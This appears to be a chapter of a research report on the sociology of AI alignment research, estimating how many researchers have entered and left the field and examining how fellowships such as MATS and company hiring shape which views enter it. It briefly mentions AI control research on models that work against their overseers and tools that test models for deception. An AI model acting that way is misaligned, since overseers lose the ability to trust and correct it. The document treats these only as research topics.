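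As in mathematics, the incumbents who left were the less established ones. They had published less, had fewer citations and were somewhat more junior, with about 13 years since their first paper compared with 15 for those who stayed. Once Bao and colleagues allowed for these differences, persistence before 2013 made no clear difference to who left, so there is no sign that the most committed defenders of the old methods were forced out.

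By 2022 the number of sample members publishing in a year had recovered to 841, close to the 850 in 2007. But both conferences had grown several times over, so these incumbents were now a minority among people who had mostly learned deep learning from the start. Newcomers could therefore account for much of the field's change in opinion even if many incumbents converted. Because the study follows only people who were there before 2013, it can't be used to estimate the entry term in the decomposition of opinion change.

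Working with new colleagues may have been one way incumbents came to adopt the new methods. After 2013, incumbents wrote a rising share of their papers with people they had never worked with before. Some of these co-authors were presumably newcomers who knew the new methods, though the data show only that they were new to that incumbent. Some American mathematicians avoided losses by working with émigrés. Together, the two cases suggest that the effect of an influx on incumbents depends partly on whether they work with the newcomers.

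### What carries over to alignment research

If alignment research follows these cases, its early members may well lose influence even if no one refutes their arguments. If 300 experimenters join a field of 70 experimenters and 30 agent foundations theorists, the theorists' arguments are as good as before, but a new student will find most of the available mentors, referees and readers among the 370 experimenters.

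Competition for posts should be less severe in alignment than it was in mathematics, because the number of jobs has grown along with the number of researchers. An experimenter hired by an AI company usually hasn't taken a post that would otherwise have gone to a theorist. But this holds only while funding keeps growing. Researchers compete for readers even then, because no one has more time to read as the field grows.

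A more important difference between deep learning and alignment is that the main disputes in alignment have no shared test. AlexNet won on a test that its rivals also used, so a researcher who still preferred the old methods for recognising photographs had to explain away a measured result. Machine learning's shift to neural networks was therefore good evidence that they worked better, but a similar shift of alignment research towards experiments would be much weaker evidence that experiments on present models are enough.

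Soviet mathematicians left because their country was collapsing, and they had chosen their topics long before they knew they would compete with Americans. People who enter alignment research, by contrast, choose the field and can see which topics have job openings. Those who are convinced that the problem is hopeless or trivial may never apply. Newcomers who choose a field can therefore differ from its established researchers in opinion as well as in skills.

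Finally, the displaced American mathematicians and the émigrés didn't disagree about mathematics, so losing a specialist in integral equations changed what mathematicians worked on but not what they thought was true. In alignment, topics and opinions are harder to separate, since people who work on agent foundations often do so because they expect present methods to fail. If jobs in that area became scarce and the pattern from mathematics held, the youngest theorists would leave first and the senior ones would stay on with few successors. The field would become more optimistic as theorists left.

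## Who has entered alignment research, and who has left?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Its author had estimated about 300 for 2022. Technical AI safety is a little broader than alignment research because it also includes work such as defending AI systems against attackers. Another 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

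If both technical figures are right, at least half of the researchers in 2025 had joined the field within the previous three years. Both figures are rough, and the growth rate they imply is even less precise.

### How good are the numbers?

For the 2025 count, the author searched the web for organisations, found about 70, and estimated the technical staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. Each final figure was "an intuitive guess", and the guesses for organisations still active add up to 604 people. The 2022 figure, from *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, was estimated in a similar way. After publication, the author raised the figures for both DeepMind and OpenAI from five to ten.

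A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that the 2025 count misses university researchers who work on safety but don't use the label. The reader estimated the center's technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the count, and thought that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list includes only one Chinese group, with ten people at Peking University.

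The count is even less certain for the AI companies. It includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, 85 in all. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a much higher estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at these three companies and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. The three companies said even this was too low but gave no figures of their own.

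The gap exists partly because Glass.ai also included people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health. But the choice of source greatly changes the companies' share of the field, from 14 per cent with 85 people to about 42 per cent with 373, if the rest of the field stays the same size.

The figures for earlier years are the weakest. The author fitted an exponential curve to the years 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21 per cent a year. But the underlying table uses each organisation's current headcount for every year it has existed, so it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. The table's total for 2015 is 56 people. A reader who was in the field at the time guessed 30 at most, and the author agreed that 56 was too high. Starting from 30 instead raises average annual growth over the next ten years from 27 to 35 per cent.

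Another reader noticed that the author's figures for past years keep rising. The 2022 estimate put fewer than 50 people in the field in 2016, and the 2025 estimate put more than 100. If each new count includes people whom earlier counts missed, the present total may be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The author replied that the change partly reflects the new way of filling in earlier years, so a correction of that size is probably too large. Apparently nobody had published a reliable newer count by the spring of 2026. Growth of 21 per cent would have brought the total to about 730 that year.

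### How many are recent arrivals?

Suppose a field grows by a fraction g each year, and a fraction x of the people already in it leaves each year. After k years the field is (1 + g)ᵏ times its original size, and (1 − x)ᵏ of the original members remain. The share of today's members who arrived in the last k years is therefore

1 − ((1 − x)/(1 + g))ᵏ

If the field grew by 21 per cent a year and nobody left, 44 per cent of its current members arrived in the last three years. If a tenth of the earlier members left each year, the share is 59 per cent. The table shows how these shares vary with the growth rate. Its lowest growth rate comes from taking the 2025 count's staff figures at face value, which puts 386 people in the field in 2022.

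| Basis for growth from 2022 to 2025 | Growth per year | Recent arrivals, no exits | Recent arrivals, 10% exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff applied to 2022 (386 to 604) | 16% | 36% | 53% |
| Fitted curve | 21% | 44% | 59% |
| Separate estimates (300 to 600) | 26% | 50% | 64% |

An annual exit rate of about 10 per cent is plausible for recent entrants. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the largest fellowship programme in the field, reported that 80 per cent of participants from before 2025 were working on AI safety. If they had finished about two years earlier on average, a 10 per cent annual exit rate would leave 81 per cent. However, the formula uses the exit rate of people who were already in the field at the start of the period, which nobody seems to have measured.

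An undercount doesn't change the share of recent arrivals if every year's figure is too low by the same proportion. The share would change if the count missed a larger proportion of newcomers than of veterans, or the reverse.

The conclusion is much safer over ten years. Whether the field had 30 or 56 people in 2015, more than nine in ten of those counted in 2025 arrived later, even if none of the original members left. Persuasion among the early community can therefore explain very little of any change in the field's balance of views since then. If all 56 had stayed and changed sides, the overall share would have moved by only nine percentage points.

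Over three years, persuasion can account for more of the change in the field's views. Recent arrivals make up 59 per cent of the field and stayers 41 per cent, so a 20-point shift in the share of stayers who hold a view would move the share across the whole field by about eight points.

### Papers by people outside the count

The number of AI safety papers has grown far faster than the number of staff. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences from 2019 onwards. It classed 9 as AI safety papers in 2019, 48 in 2022, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count was 999 before NeurIPS had taken place, or 8.3 per cent of the papers accepted by ICLR and ICML that year.

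The number of safety papers grew fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while the estimated headcount doubled. Some of the difference could come from labelling. A paper on making image classifiers robust might have mentioned only accuracy in 2019, but might now use the word "safety" in its abstract. But the affiliations and acknowledgements suggest that many authors come from outside the organisations in the headcount. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of such links, which is too few to change the pattern.

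Many of these authors are presumably university machine learning researchers who have taken up a safety topic. Whatever their age, they are new to alignment research, much like the established biologists who moved into a subfield after its leading scientist died. Some will write one paper on getting a chatbot to break its rules and then return to other subjects. The results of a survey of the field will depend on whether it includes them.

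### Fellowship programmes

People from outside the field now usually enter through a fellowship programme, a paid, mentored placement that lasts a few months. MATS has run since late 2021 and pairs its fellows with established researchers for about three months. Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). In autumn 2026 the programme moved from two cohorts a year to three, as announced in its call for applications (MATS 2026).

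MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants and says that 75 per cent of alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security. If that share holds for all 631, it comes to about 470 people. Some of them work on policy, so they should be compared with all 1,100 people in the 2025 count, technical and non-technical. Either MATS has trained a large part of the field or the count is well below the true number, and probably both are true.

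The programmes' figures on their alumni may be too favourable, since people with good news are more likely to reply to a former programme. MATS gives this warning about its 2025 alumni survey, which 123 people answered. An outside check of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine programmes, including MATS, also put the share still in AI safety at around 80 per cent, but the person who did it judged by eye who counted as working in the field. About 30 of these alumni worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

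The line between staying in alignment research and leaving it is unclear. In the 2024 survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model.

Anthropic runs its own fellowship programme and says in its call for applications that it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Each works for four months on an experimental project with a mentor from the company. Over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic. At that rate, 200 fellows would yield about 70 hires, while the 2025 count includes 40 people at the company in total.

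Shorter or part-time courses feed these programmes. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers practical alignment research skills, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) calls it an on-ramp to the research programmes. SPAR offers part-time remote projects under a mentor. Among the alumni profiles, 13 people had done both SPAR and MATS, and 7 had done both ARENA and MATS. Pivotal, another research fellowship, has had 129 alumni over seven cohorts. It lists the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's fellowship among their later employers.

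About a fifth of the alumni in the profiles had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the intakes of different programmes would count some people twice.

The largest mismatch in the numbers is between fellows and research posts, and repeat fellows can't account for it. Fellowship programmes were on course to turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. A field of 604 that grows by 21 per cent and loses 10 per cent of its members each year has room for only about 190 newcomers. Even if the field were really twice that size, most fellows would not find a full-time research post in it that year. Some go into policy or back to a doctorate, and others may wait. Even organisations with money for salaries often lack the senior researchers to supervise juniors, which limits how many they can hire.

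A study of opinion therefore has no single obvious way to define "entrant". A survey of everyone who has completed a fellowship would include far more newcomers than one limited to people with permanent research jobs.

### What the newcomers did before

Some of these newcomers have no training in machine learning. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning, and says that it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. MATS also welcomes technical researchers without experience in machine learning. Participants featured on its website include Joseph Bloom, who studied computational biology and statistics and now heads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn, who has a doctorate in machine learning and founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

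Many newcomers learn to do experiments on language models as they enter the field. Their skills may change a good deal in the two years after they apply, and their opinions could too.

Not all newcomers are at the start of their careers. Anthropic has added a residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and MATS has added a salaried residency of up to two years for researchers with their own agendas. cleverhack also lists a fellowship for senior security professionals. These programs offer few places compared with the ordinary fellowships, and MATS plans to take at most 30 residents a year.

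### New employers

Organisations that did not exist when the recent growth began have done much of the hiring. In the 2025 count, 243 of the 604 people, or 40 per cent, work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced AI models, is the largest employer on the list, with 50 technical staff, ahead of Anthropic. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, has 31, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has 29.

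This 40 per cent does not measure how many people are new to the field. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, so some of its staff had only changed employer, and older organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired many newcomers. But nearly all of the new organisations work by experiment, so most of the new openings after 2022 were in experimental work.

### Who has left

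Three organisations on the 2025 list had stopped doing technical research by that year. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, closed in April 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended most of its technical work that year, and so did a group at New York University led by Samuel Bowman, who had moved to Anthropic. Together they account for 25 people.

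Losing 25 people can't have changed the field's balance of views very much. If all 25 held some view in 2022, and half of the other 361 people on the list did too, their departure would have lowered the view's share from 53 to 50 per cent. By contrast, the 243 people at newer organisations could have lowered it by 12 points if they were all entrants and only a fifth of them held the view.

The reasons for leaving matter because they determine whether the leavers differed from those who stayed. The Oxford institute closed after a long conflict with the university's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money. That had little to do with whether its researchers were right about AI. MIRI's leaders, however, moved from technical research to policy and public communication because they no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. The field is divided on that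 question, so with them gone, the group that remains is more optimistic on average.

MIRI also shows how much the apparent turnover depends on how the field is defined. The 2025 count removes MIRI's ten technical researchers and adds five people to the list of advocates. Some of the field's best-known pessimists would disappear from a survey of technical researchers but remain in one that included policy and advocacy.

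Researchers who leave an AI company often stay in the field too. In 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Within a year, OpenAI had disbanded the team and both leaders had left. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety and went to Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in distress, has since made the same move and now reports to him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Such moves can change what a company works on and what its staff believe, but they don't count as entering or leaving the field.

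Other departures look more like real exits. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026).

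Only some of these cases bear on disputes about alignment. Hitzig objected to a business strategy, and Sharma gave no specific reason. Coxon is the clearest example of someone leaving because he thought the technology was dangerous. If worried researchers resign more often than others, the safety staff of AI companies will become less worried on average over time. Three resignations that made the news can't show whether this is happening. Finding out would require exit rates for both groups, and the companies don't even publish how many safety researchers they have.

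### The shrinking share of theory

Departures reduced agent foundations much more than they reduced the field as a whole. The 2025 count lists 386 people for 2022, of whom 17, or 4.4 per cent, were at the three agent foundations organisations that existed then. By 2025 MIRI had gone and a new organisation had added one person, which left 8 out of 604, or 1.3 per cent. If no organisation on the list had closed, there would have been 18 out of 629, or 2.9 per cent. On these figures, growth elsewhere explains about half of the fall in the share, and MIRI's exit the other half.

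The numbers are so small that a wrong guess about one organisation would change the split. The categories also apply to whole organisations, so they miss a theorist in a mostly experimental group. They separate agent foundations from other theoretical work, such as the Alignment Research Center's. A mathematician who left MIRI and carried on independently would probably be missing too, since the list includes only two researchers who work alone.

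The conference papers show a similar pattern. Of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 were on training methods for alignment. Only 27, or 1.2 per cent, were on agent foundations, but conference counts can miss theoretical work because theorists have often published on forums such as LessWrong instead. Only 9 papers were on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers, although this is the main subject of Redwood Research, a well-known alignment organisation with about ten technical staff.

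Theory is better represented among people who are trying to enter the field. Applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort could choose more than one track, including a theory track that covers agent foundations. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 687 of 2,203 applicants chose the theory track, as did 36 of the 126 people who received offers. Since 107 of those 126 had chosen the empirical track, at most 19 of them chose theory without also choosing the empirical track.

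Choosing an extra track takes applicants little effort, so these numbers overstate how many people want a career in theory. But 36 is more than four times the number of people at active agent foundations organisations in the 2025 count, so a lack of interest among newcomers seems unlikely to fully explain theory's small share. Some people also start in theory and then leave it. Thomas Larsen had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how agents should learn, before he took part in MATS in 2022. He then worked at MIRI, left to found an advocacy organisation, and now does research at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI.

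### Research by AI agents

Headcounts will become a less useful measure of who does the research as AI agents take over more of it. Agents can already write code for experiments and run some of the tests. In Petri, for example, a tool on Anthropic's list of its fellows' published work, one model holds long conversations with another to look for bad behaviour. Automation has also begun to shift demand towards experienced researchers who can choose problems and judge results. If this continues, the number of junior posts may grow more slowly than the amount of research. New cohorts would then replace older ones more slowly, and a few incumbents with many agents could produce as much work as a large group of newcomers.

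## How do fellowships and laboratory hiring decide which views enter the field?

MATS's published criteria for fellows do not require a particular view of how hard alignment is. But MATS decides who may mentor and what to test, mentors decide whom to admit and recommend, and employers decide whom to hire. Any of these decisions can unintentionally favour one side of a dispute.

Fellowships and laboratories can shape which views enter the field through selection, by choosing people who already have certain views or skills, or through socialisation, as training, mentors and colleagues change people's views after they enter. If selection explains what fellows believe, they will differ from rejected applicants on arrival, whereas under socialisation the two groups will start out alike and diverge later.

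A hypothetical applicant to MATS's winter 2027 cohort is a mathematician who can program. She thinks advanced AI is dangerous but doubts that experiments on current models reveal much about far stronger ones.

### Who chooses the mentors

A MATS fellow can work only with mentors whom MATS has already accepted. MATS says it wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets" and relies on outside advisers to assemble it. In the winter 2024–25 round, as MATS describes it, staff chose the advisers, advisers rated the mentors, mentors chose the fellows, and fellows often chose their own projects.

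In that round, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had only about 80 places. Staff listed about 100 possible advisers to assess the applicants and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. Six of the 12 worked on control or on attacking models to find their weaknesses, six on interpretability and one on agent foundations, though most worked in several areas. The advisers scored the mentor applicants from 1 to 10, and MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset any bias among the advisers.

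A panel like this could easily have favoured experimenters. The table shows how each kind of research fared. "AI agency" covers agent foundations and work on how AI systems might cooperate or learn people's values.

| Track | Candidates | Accepted as mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
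| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Overall, 44 per cent of candidates became mentors, and the rate for agency researchers was close to that average. Interpretability researchers, most of whom run experiments, had the lowest rate. There is no sign here that the advisers were keeping theorists out, though the numbers are small, and two more acceptances would have raised the agency rate to 53 per cent. Agency mentors did have fewer fellows each, an average of 1.7 compared with 2.6 in interpretability, but some may have wanted fewer.

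Even so, the mix of mentors at MATS has moved towards experimental work. In 2022 MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", and the mentors named by SERI (2022), the Stanford group then running the programme, included the theorists John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong. The name no longer includes "Theory". In the discussion under his 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd acknowledged a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors. If the advisers didn't cause this shift, it most likely happened because the pool of available mentors changed, since most of the organisations founded after 2022 do experimental work.

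Former MATS fellows also help to choose who teaches the next cohort. The advisers on that choice included Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who founded Apollo Research, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised about 60 fellows. For summer 2025, MATS added several advisers, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who is associated with ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

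### What the application tests

The first stage of the winter 2027 MATS application tests little that bears on the field's disputes. According to MATS, applicants write two answers of 200 to 600 words, name two referees and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advance on the empirical track may then take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment and a test of research taste, or judgment about what is worth working on. Theory applicants skip both. The remaining applicants then apply to particular streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared agenda. The mentors rank their applicants, often after interviews and work tests, and a matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

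A coding test can change the balance of opinion without measuring opinions, if strong programmers tend to hold different views from strong mathematicians. It may also be a poor guide to research ability. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data, examines a commercial coding test that MATS used in earlier cohorts. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among admitted fellows, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work.

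That second result is weaker evidence against the test than it looks. Most admitted fellows had scored well, so their scores varied too little to predict much, and those with low scores presumably got in because they were strong in other ways. The analysis still recommends giving the test less weight. Everything in the application explained only 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. MATS probably can't select for views any more precisely than it selects for ability.

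Views matter more when applicants have to explain what their work is for. On the empirical track, MATS expects fellows to be able to say why a line of experiments would reduce the risk from the most advanced models. The 2026 analysis recommends keeping a score for the applicant's "theory of change" (their account of how their work would make AI safer) because it is an effective screen that takes little effort.

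The empirical track selects for two beliefs, that advanced AI poses a serious risk and that experiments on present models can help to reduce it. A mathematician who holds only the first could pretend to hold the second, or she could apply to the theory track, where MATS is betting that more of the current empirical methods won't settle some of the hardest questions. The two tracks sort applicants by whether they think experiments are informative, so the balance of views among new fellows depends on how many places each track has. Neither track selects for optimism, since someone can think that alignment will probably fail and that experiments are still the best chance of success.

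Research taste is harder to assess. In an account of its summer 2023 programme, MATS defined it as good judgement about research direction, including which assumptions to question and when to abandon a line of research. An applicant who questions the assumption behind a mentor's agenda may be showing excellent taste, but the mentor may well conclude that she lacks it. Assessing applicants for taste could therefore favour those who agree with the mentor, even if everyone involved believes they are measuring skill.

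Recent changes may also have made selection more uniform. Until 2025, MATS mentors mostly judged the people who applied to them, and MATS told applicants that the process was not standardised between streams. An unusual candidate needed to convince only one mentor. In summer 2026, a language model first scored applications against common criteria, and on the empirical track the people with the highest combined scores, about 600 of them, went on to the mentors. References from AI safety organisations also counted for more than others, which favours people the field already knows.

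### Ten weeks with a mentor

Nanda continues selecting candidates for his stream after they have started work. Ha (2025), who works at MATS, wrote that about 32 candidates for summer 2026 would do a five-week online trial and about eight of them would go on to the full programme. Those who passed would have had five weeks to learn what Nanda considers a good project, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether he had picked people who already agreed with him or had persuaded them.

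Nanda's criteria for projects involve a disputed question. MATS describes his approach as identifying what stands between the present and a good outcome, then working on the problems that researchers can usefully study on today's models. Someone who thinks the essential problems don't appear in today's models would find little to work on with him.

Fellows' freedom to choose a project varies by stream. In MATS's ten-week *Autumn 2026* programme, researchers at Anthropic pitch projects in the first week. Fellows may also pitch their own, and they try out some projects before stating their preferences. In a cybersecurity stream, fellows choose the tactics but not the direction. In the summer 2026 agent foundations stream, the mentor and fellow aimed to agree on a topic by the second week. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, by a participant in the summer 2023 programme, explains that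 some mentors mainly want engineers to run their experiments, while others want people who will develop their own lines of research.

The ten-week timetable suits experiments better than theory. MATS expects fellows on the empirical track to finish with something concrete, such as a paper or a set of tests. It expects papers or formal results from theory fellows too, but acknowledges that theory takes longer and expects many of them to keep refining their results after the programme. An experimenter can train several models and write up the results in ten weeks. A theorist may spend that time discovering that her definition doesn't work, which could be real progress but leaves her with little to present.

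Fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, which gives theorists some protection from this pressure. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of the fellow's research plan and poster (MATS, 2026). In recent cohorts about 80 per cent of applicants were accepted, so this step doesn't filter out many people. MATS doesn't give the rate for each track, however, so theorists could still be rejected more often than others.

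It is unclear how much the programme changes fellows' opinions. Formal teaching probably changes them very little. MATS found that fellows valued required seminars and readings less than optional ones, and its strategy workshops have drawn little interest. Mentors and office mates are more likely to influence fellows, since a fellow who wins an extension may work with the same mentor for more than a year.

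In 2023, MATS described several precautions against fellows deferring too much to their mentors. It gave fellows the advice "download but don't defer" about their mentors' picture of the problem, invited speakers with opposing views and housed people from different streams together. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged. These precautions sound sensible, but apparently nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of fellows' opinions that would show whether they work.

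### What employers look for

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, is based on interviews in early 2024 with 31 researchers, funders and organisation leaders. It divides researchers into three types: "iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, "connectors" develop new ideas that link theory with experiment, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects.

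Safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted experienced iterators. They had more ideas for experiments than people to run them, and they needed programmers who could work in a very large codebase. Small organisations also wanted iterators, because most had formed around one founder's ideas and didn't need another person with a vision. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few established directions to proposals in many new ones. The report concluded that there were few openings for theory unrelated to current kinds of AI.

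A connector need not be a theorist or a pessimist. The report's examples include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who runs many experiments. Low demand for connectors therefore doesn't show that employers reject a particular view of alignment. But a team that wants people to carry out an existing agenda has little reason to hire someone who thinks the agenda is mistaken. The mathematician could pass a company's coding interview and still turn the job down, or take it and keep her doubts to herself.

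Employers sometimes made agreement an explicit condition. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented on the report that the team most needed managers, and quoted its requirement that they be "enthusiastic about our research agenda and mission". Several growing organisations that were also looking for managers told MATS that they preferred people who work well with others over people with strong opinions about strategy. That preference could exclude strongly optimistic candidates as easily as pessimistic ones, but in practice it favours the views of the organisation's leaders, because agreeing with them isn't regarded as having a strong opinion.

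MATS conducted 23 further interviews in late 2025 and found that the most persuasive evidence about a candidate was a reference from a trusted researcher who had worked with them directly. Ordinary academic references counted for little. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

A fellowship mentor also helps fellows find jobs, so the mentor's network can affect which views enter the field even if nobody selects for opinions at this stage. A fellow who spends the summer with a researcher at Anthropic gets a reference that several large employers know how to interpret. An agent foundations mentor can write an equally enthusiastic one, but far fewer organisations hire for that work.

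### The charge that hard problems lose their people

Wentworth, by then a former MATS mentor, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that selection of this kind had already set the field's direction. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth's main example involves two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence available to its overseers is misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge a question. He produces some modest results, feels he is making progress, keeps his funding and stays in alignment research,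 though Wentworth thinks he hasn't touched any of the problems that matter most.

Attrition can quickly change which problems a field works on. Suppose that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second stop each year. After two years, the share of remaining researchers working on hard problems has fallen from 50 to 24 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

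Wentworth also describes how people who stay can drift towards easier work. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of a problem, doesn't know how to start on it and turns to something easier. She then finds a reason why the easier work is useful, and her colleagues encourage her. Her case illustrates socialisation, whereas Alice and Bob illustrate selection. Wentworth suggests that an AI company's chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will adopt the views of whichever safety researcher seems least opposed to doing so.

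Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thinks most of the science students who join lack the technical depth to see a way into the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist and give them a community of their own. His remedy is also to change who enters the field rather than to persuade the people already there.

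In the post, Wentworth assumes that most alignment research misses the important problems and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He acknowledges that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. His account explains how a field could move towards tractable work for bad reasons, but the field would also move that way if the reasons were good.

Others on LessWrong have cited Planck's remark in a related criticism about careers. They argue that capable people who want to help with alignment also want a secure career, so they choose research areas that are already fairly well established. Most of the alignment researchers they polled did not expect such approaches to solve the core problems in time. If they are right, the work people do is a poor guide to what they believe, and career incentives may change a researcher's project without changing her opinion.

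The poll result doesn't show that incentives are the cause. A researcher may doubt that her approach will be enough and still think it better than the alternatives, or see it as one part of a solution. The people making the argument also offered to support unconventional projects, so they had an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### How the programmes and their defenders reply

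In 2023, Kidd replied on behalf of MATS to critics who feared that rapid recruitment would fill the field with naive or overly deferential people. He said MATS selected for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It advertised mainly within the AI safety and effective altruism communities, required some background reading and paid fellows less than an industry internship would.

This answers the worry about dilution by acknowledging that applicants are selected for holding a particular view. A filter for concern about AI risk probably keeps out people who think the problem is trivial, but it would have let in both Wentworth and the experimenters he criticises. It should therefore have had little effect on disputes among people who are already worried.

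The filter may have weakened since then. In a comment on Kidd's 2025 post, a critic claimed that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival by the end of the programme. Kidd disputed this but agreed that more and more mentors valued the ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, over knowledge of strategy. He thought this was good, and added that most of the technical mentors his critic rated highly seemed to think people could learn strategy on the job. If fellows now arrive with fewer settled opinions, their first mentors and employers will have more influence over what they come to believe, and socialisation will matter more relative to selection.

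A reviewer of Wentworth's post disputed his point about ability, objecting that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The programme's figures support the reviewer. In 2023 the typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth were undergraduates. But the same figures also show that fellows came mainly from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, so Wentworth was partly right about where the field was recruiting.

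The reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible, because researchers should work on problems where they can make progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a reason to expect experiments to be more productive, which is that almost all progress in deep learning has come from trying things out, often with crude methods, rather than from sophisticated theory. On this view, aligning such systems will probably be similar, and newcomers choose experiments because they now produce results.

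This is a reasonable argument about present systems, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's main concern. Researchers made progress in deep learning because they could see when a network failed and try again. Wentworth is worried about failures that corrupt the evidence researchers would use to notice them, and a long record of success with visible failures provides little evidence about those.

A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* offered another explanation for the decline of agent foundations. The commenter pointed out that MIRI had pioneered the approach, so when it in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed. If so, some of the decline came from persuasion, or at least from people drawing conclusions from MIRI's failure. The commenter thought their conclusion was wrong, because any serious attempt at alignment would need the kind of understanding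 that agent foundations is meant to provide.

Some programmes deliberately recruit people with other ideas. Kidd's post mentions Refine, which was set up to develop new research agendas, and a residency run by Iliad and PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from outside machine learning into the field. He wants more of these, arguing that if good ideas are scarce, the field should fund many attempts and expect most to fail.

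### Does the mix of mentors and projects fit the charge?

Fellowship admissions do not appear to be settling the dispute over theory. Mentor selection did not turn theorists away, and more than a few theory streams survived. In winter 2024–25, 13 per cent of MATS fellows worked with agency mentors, whereas only 1.3 per cent of the people in the 2025 count of the field worked at agent foundations organisations. The agency category is considerably broader than agent foundations, but if MATS were the main barrier to theorists, one would expect its percentage to be the lower of the two.

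By 2026, the MATS theory track included the Alignment Research Center's mathematical work on explaining neural networks, several kinds of interpretability, and research on whether AI systems could have welfare. Only one of the streams MATS described there was labeled agent foundations. A student could therefore enter the field through the theory track without meeting anyone who shares the early community's view of the problem.

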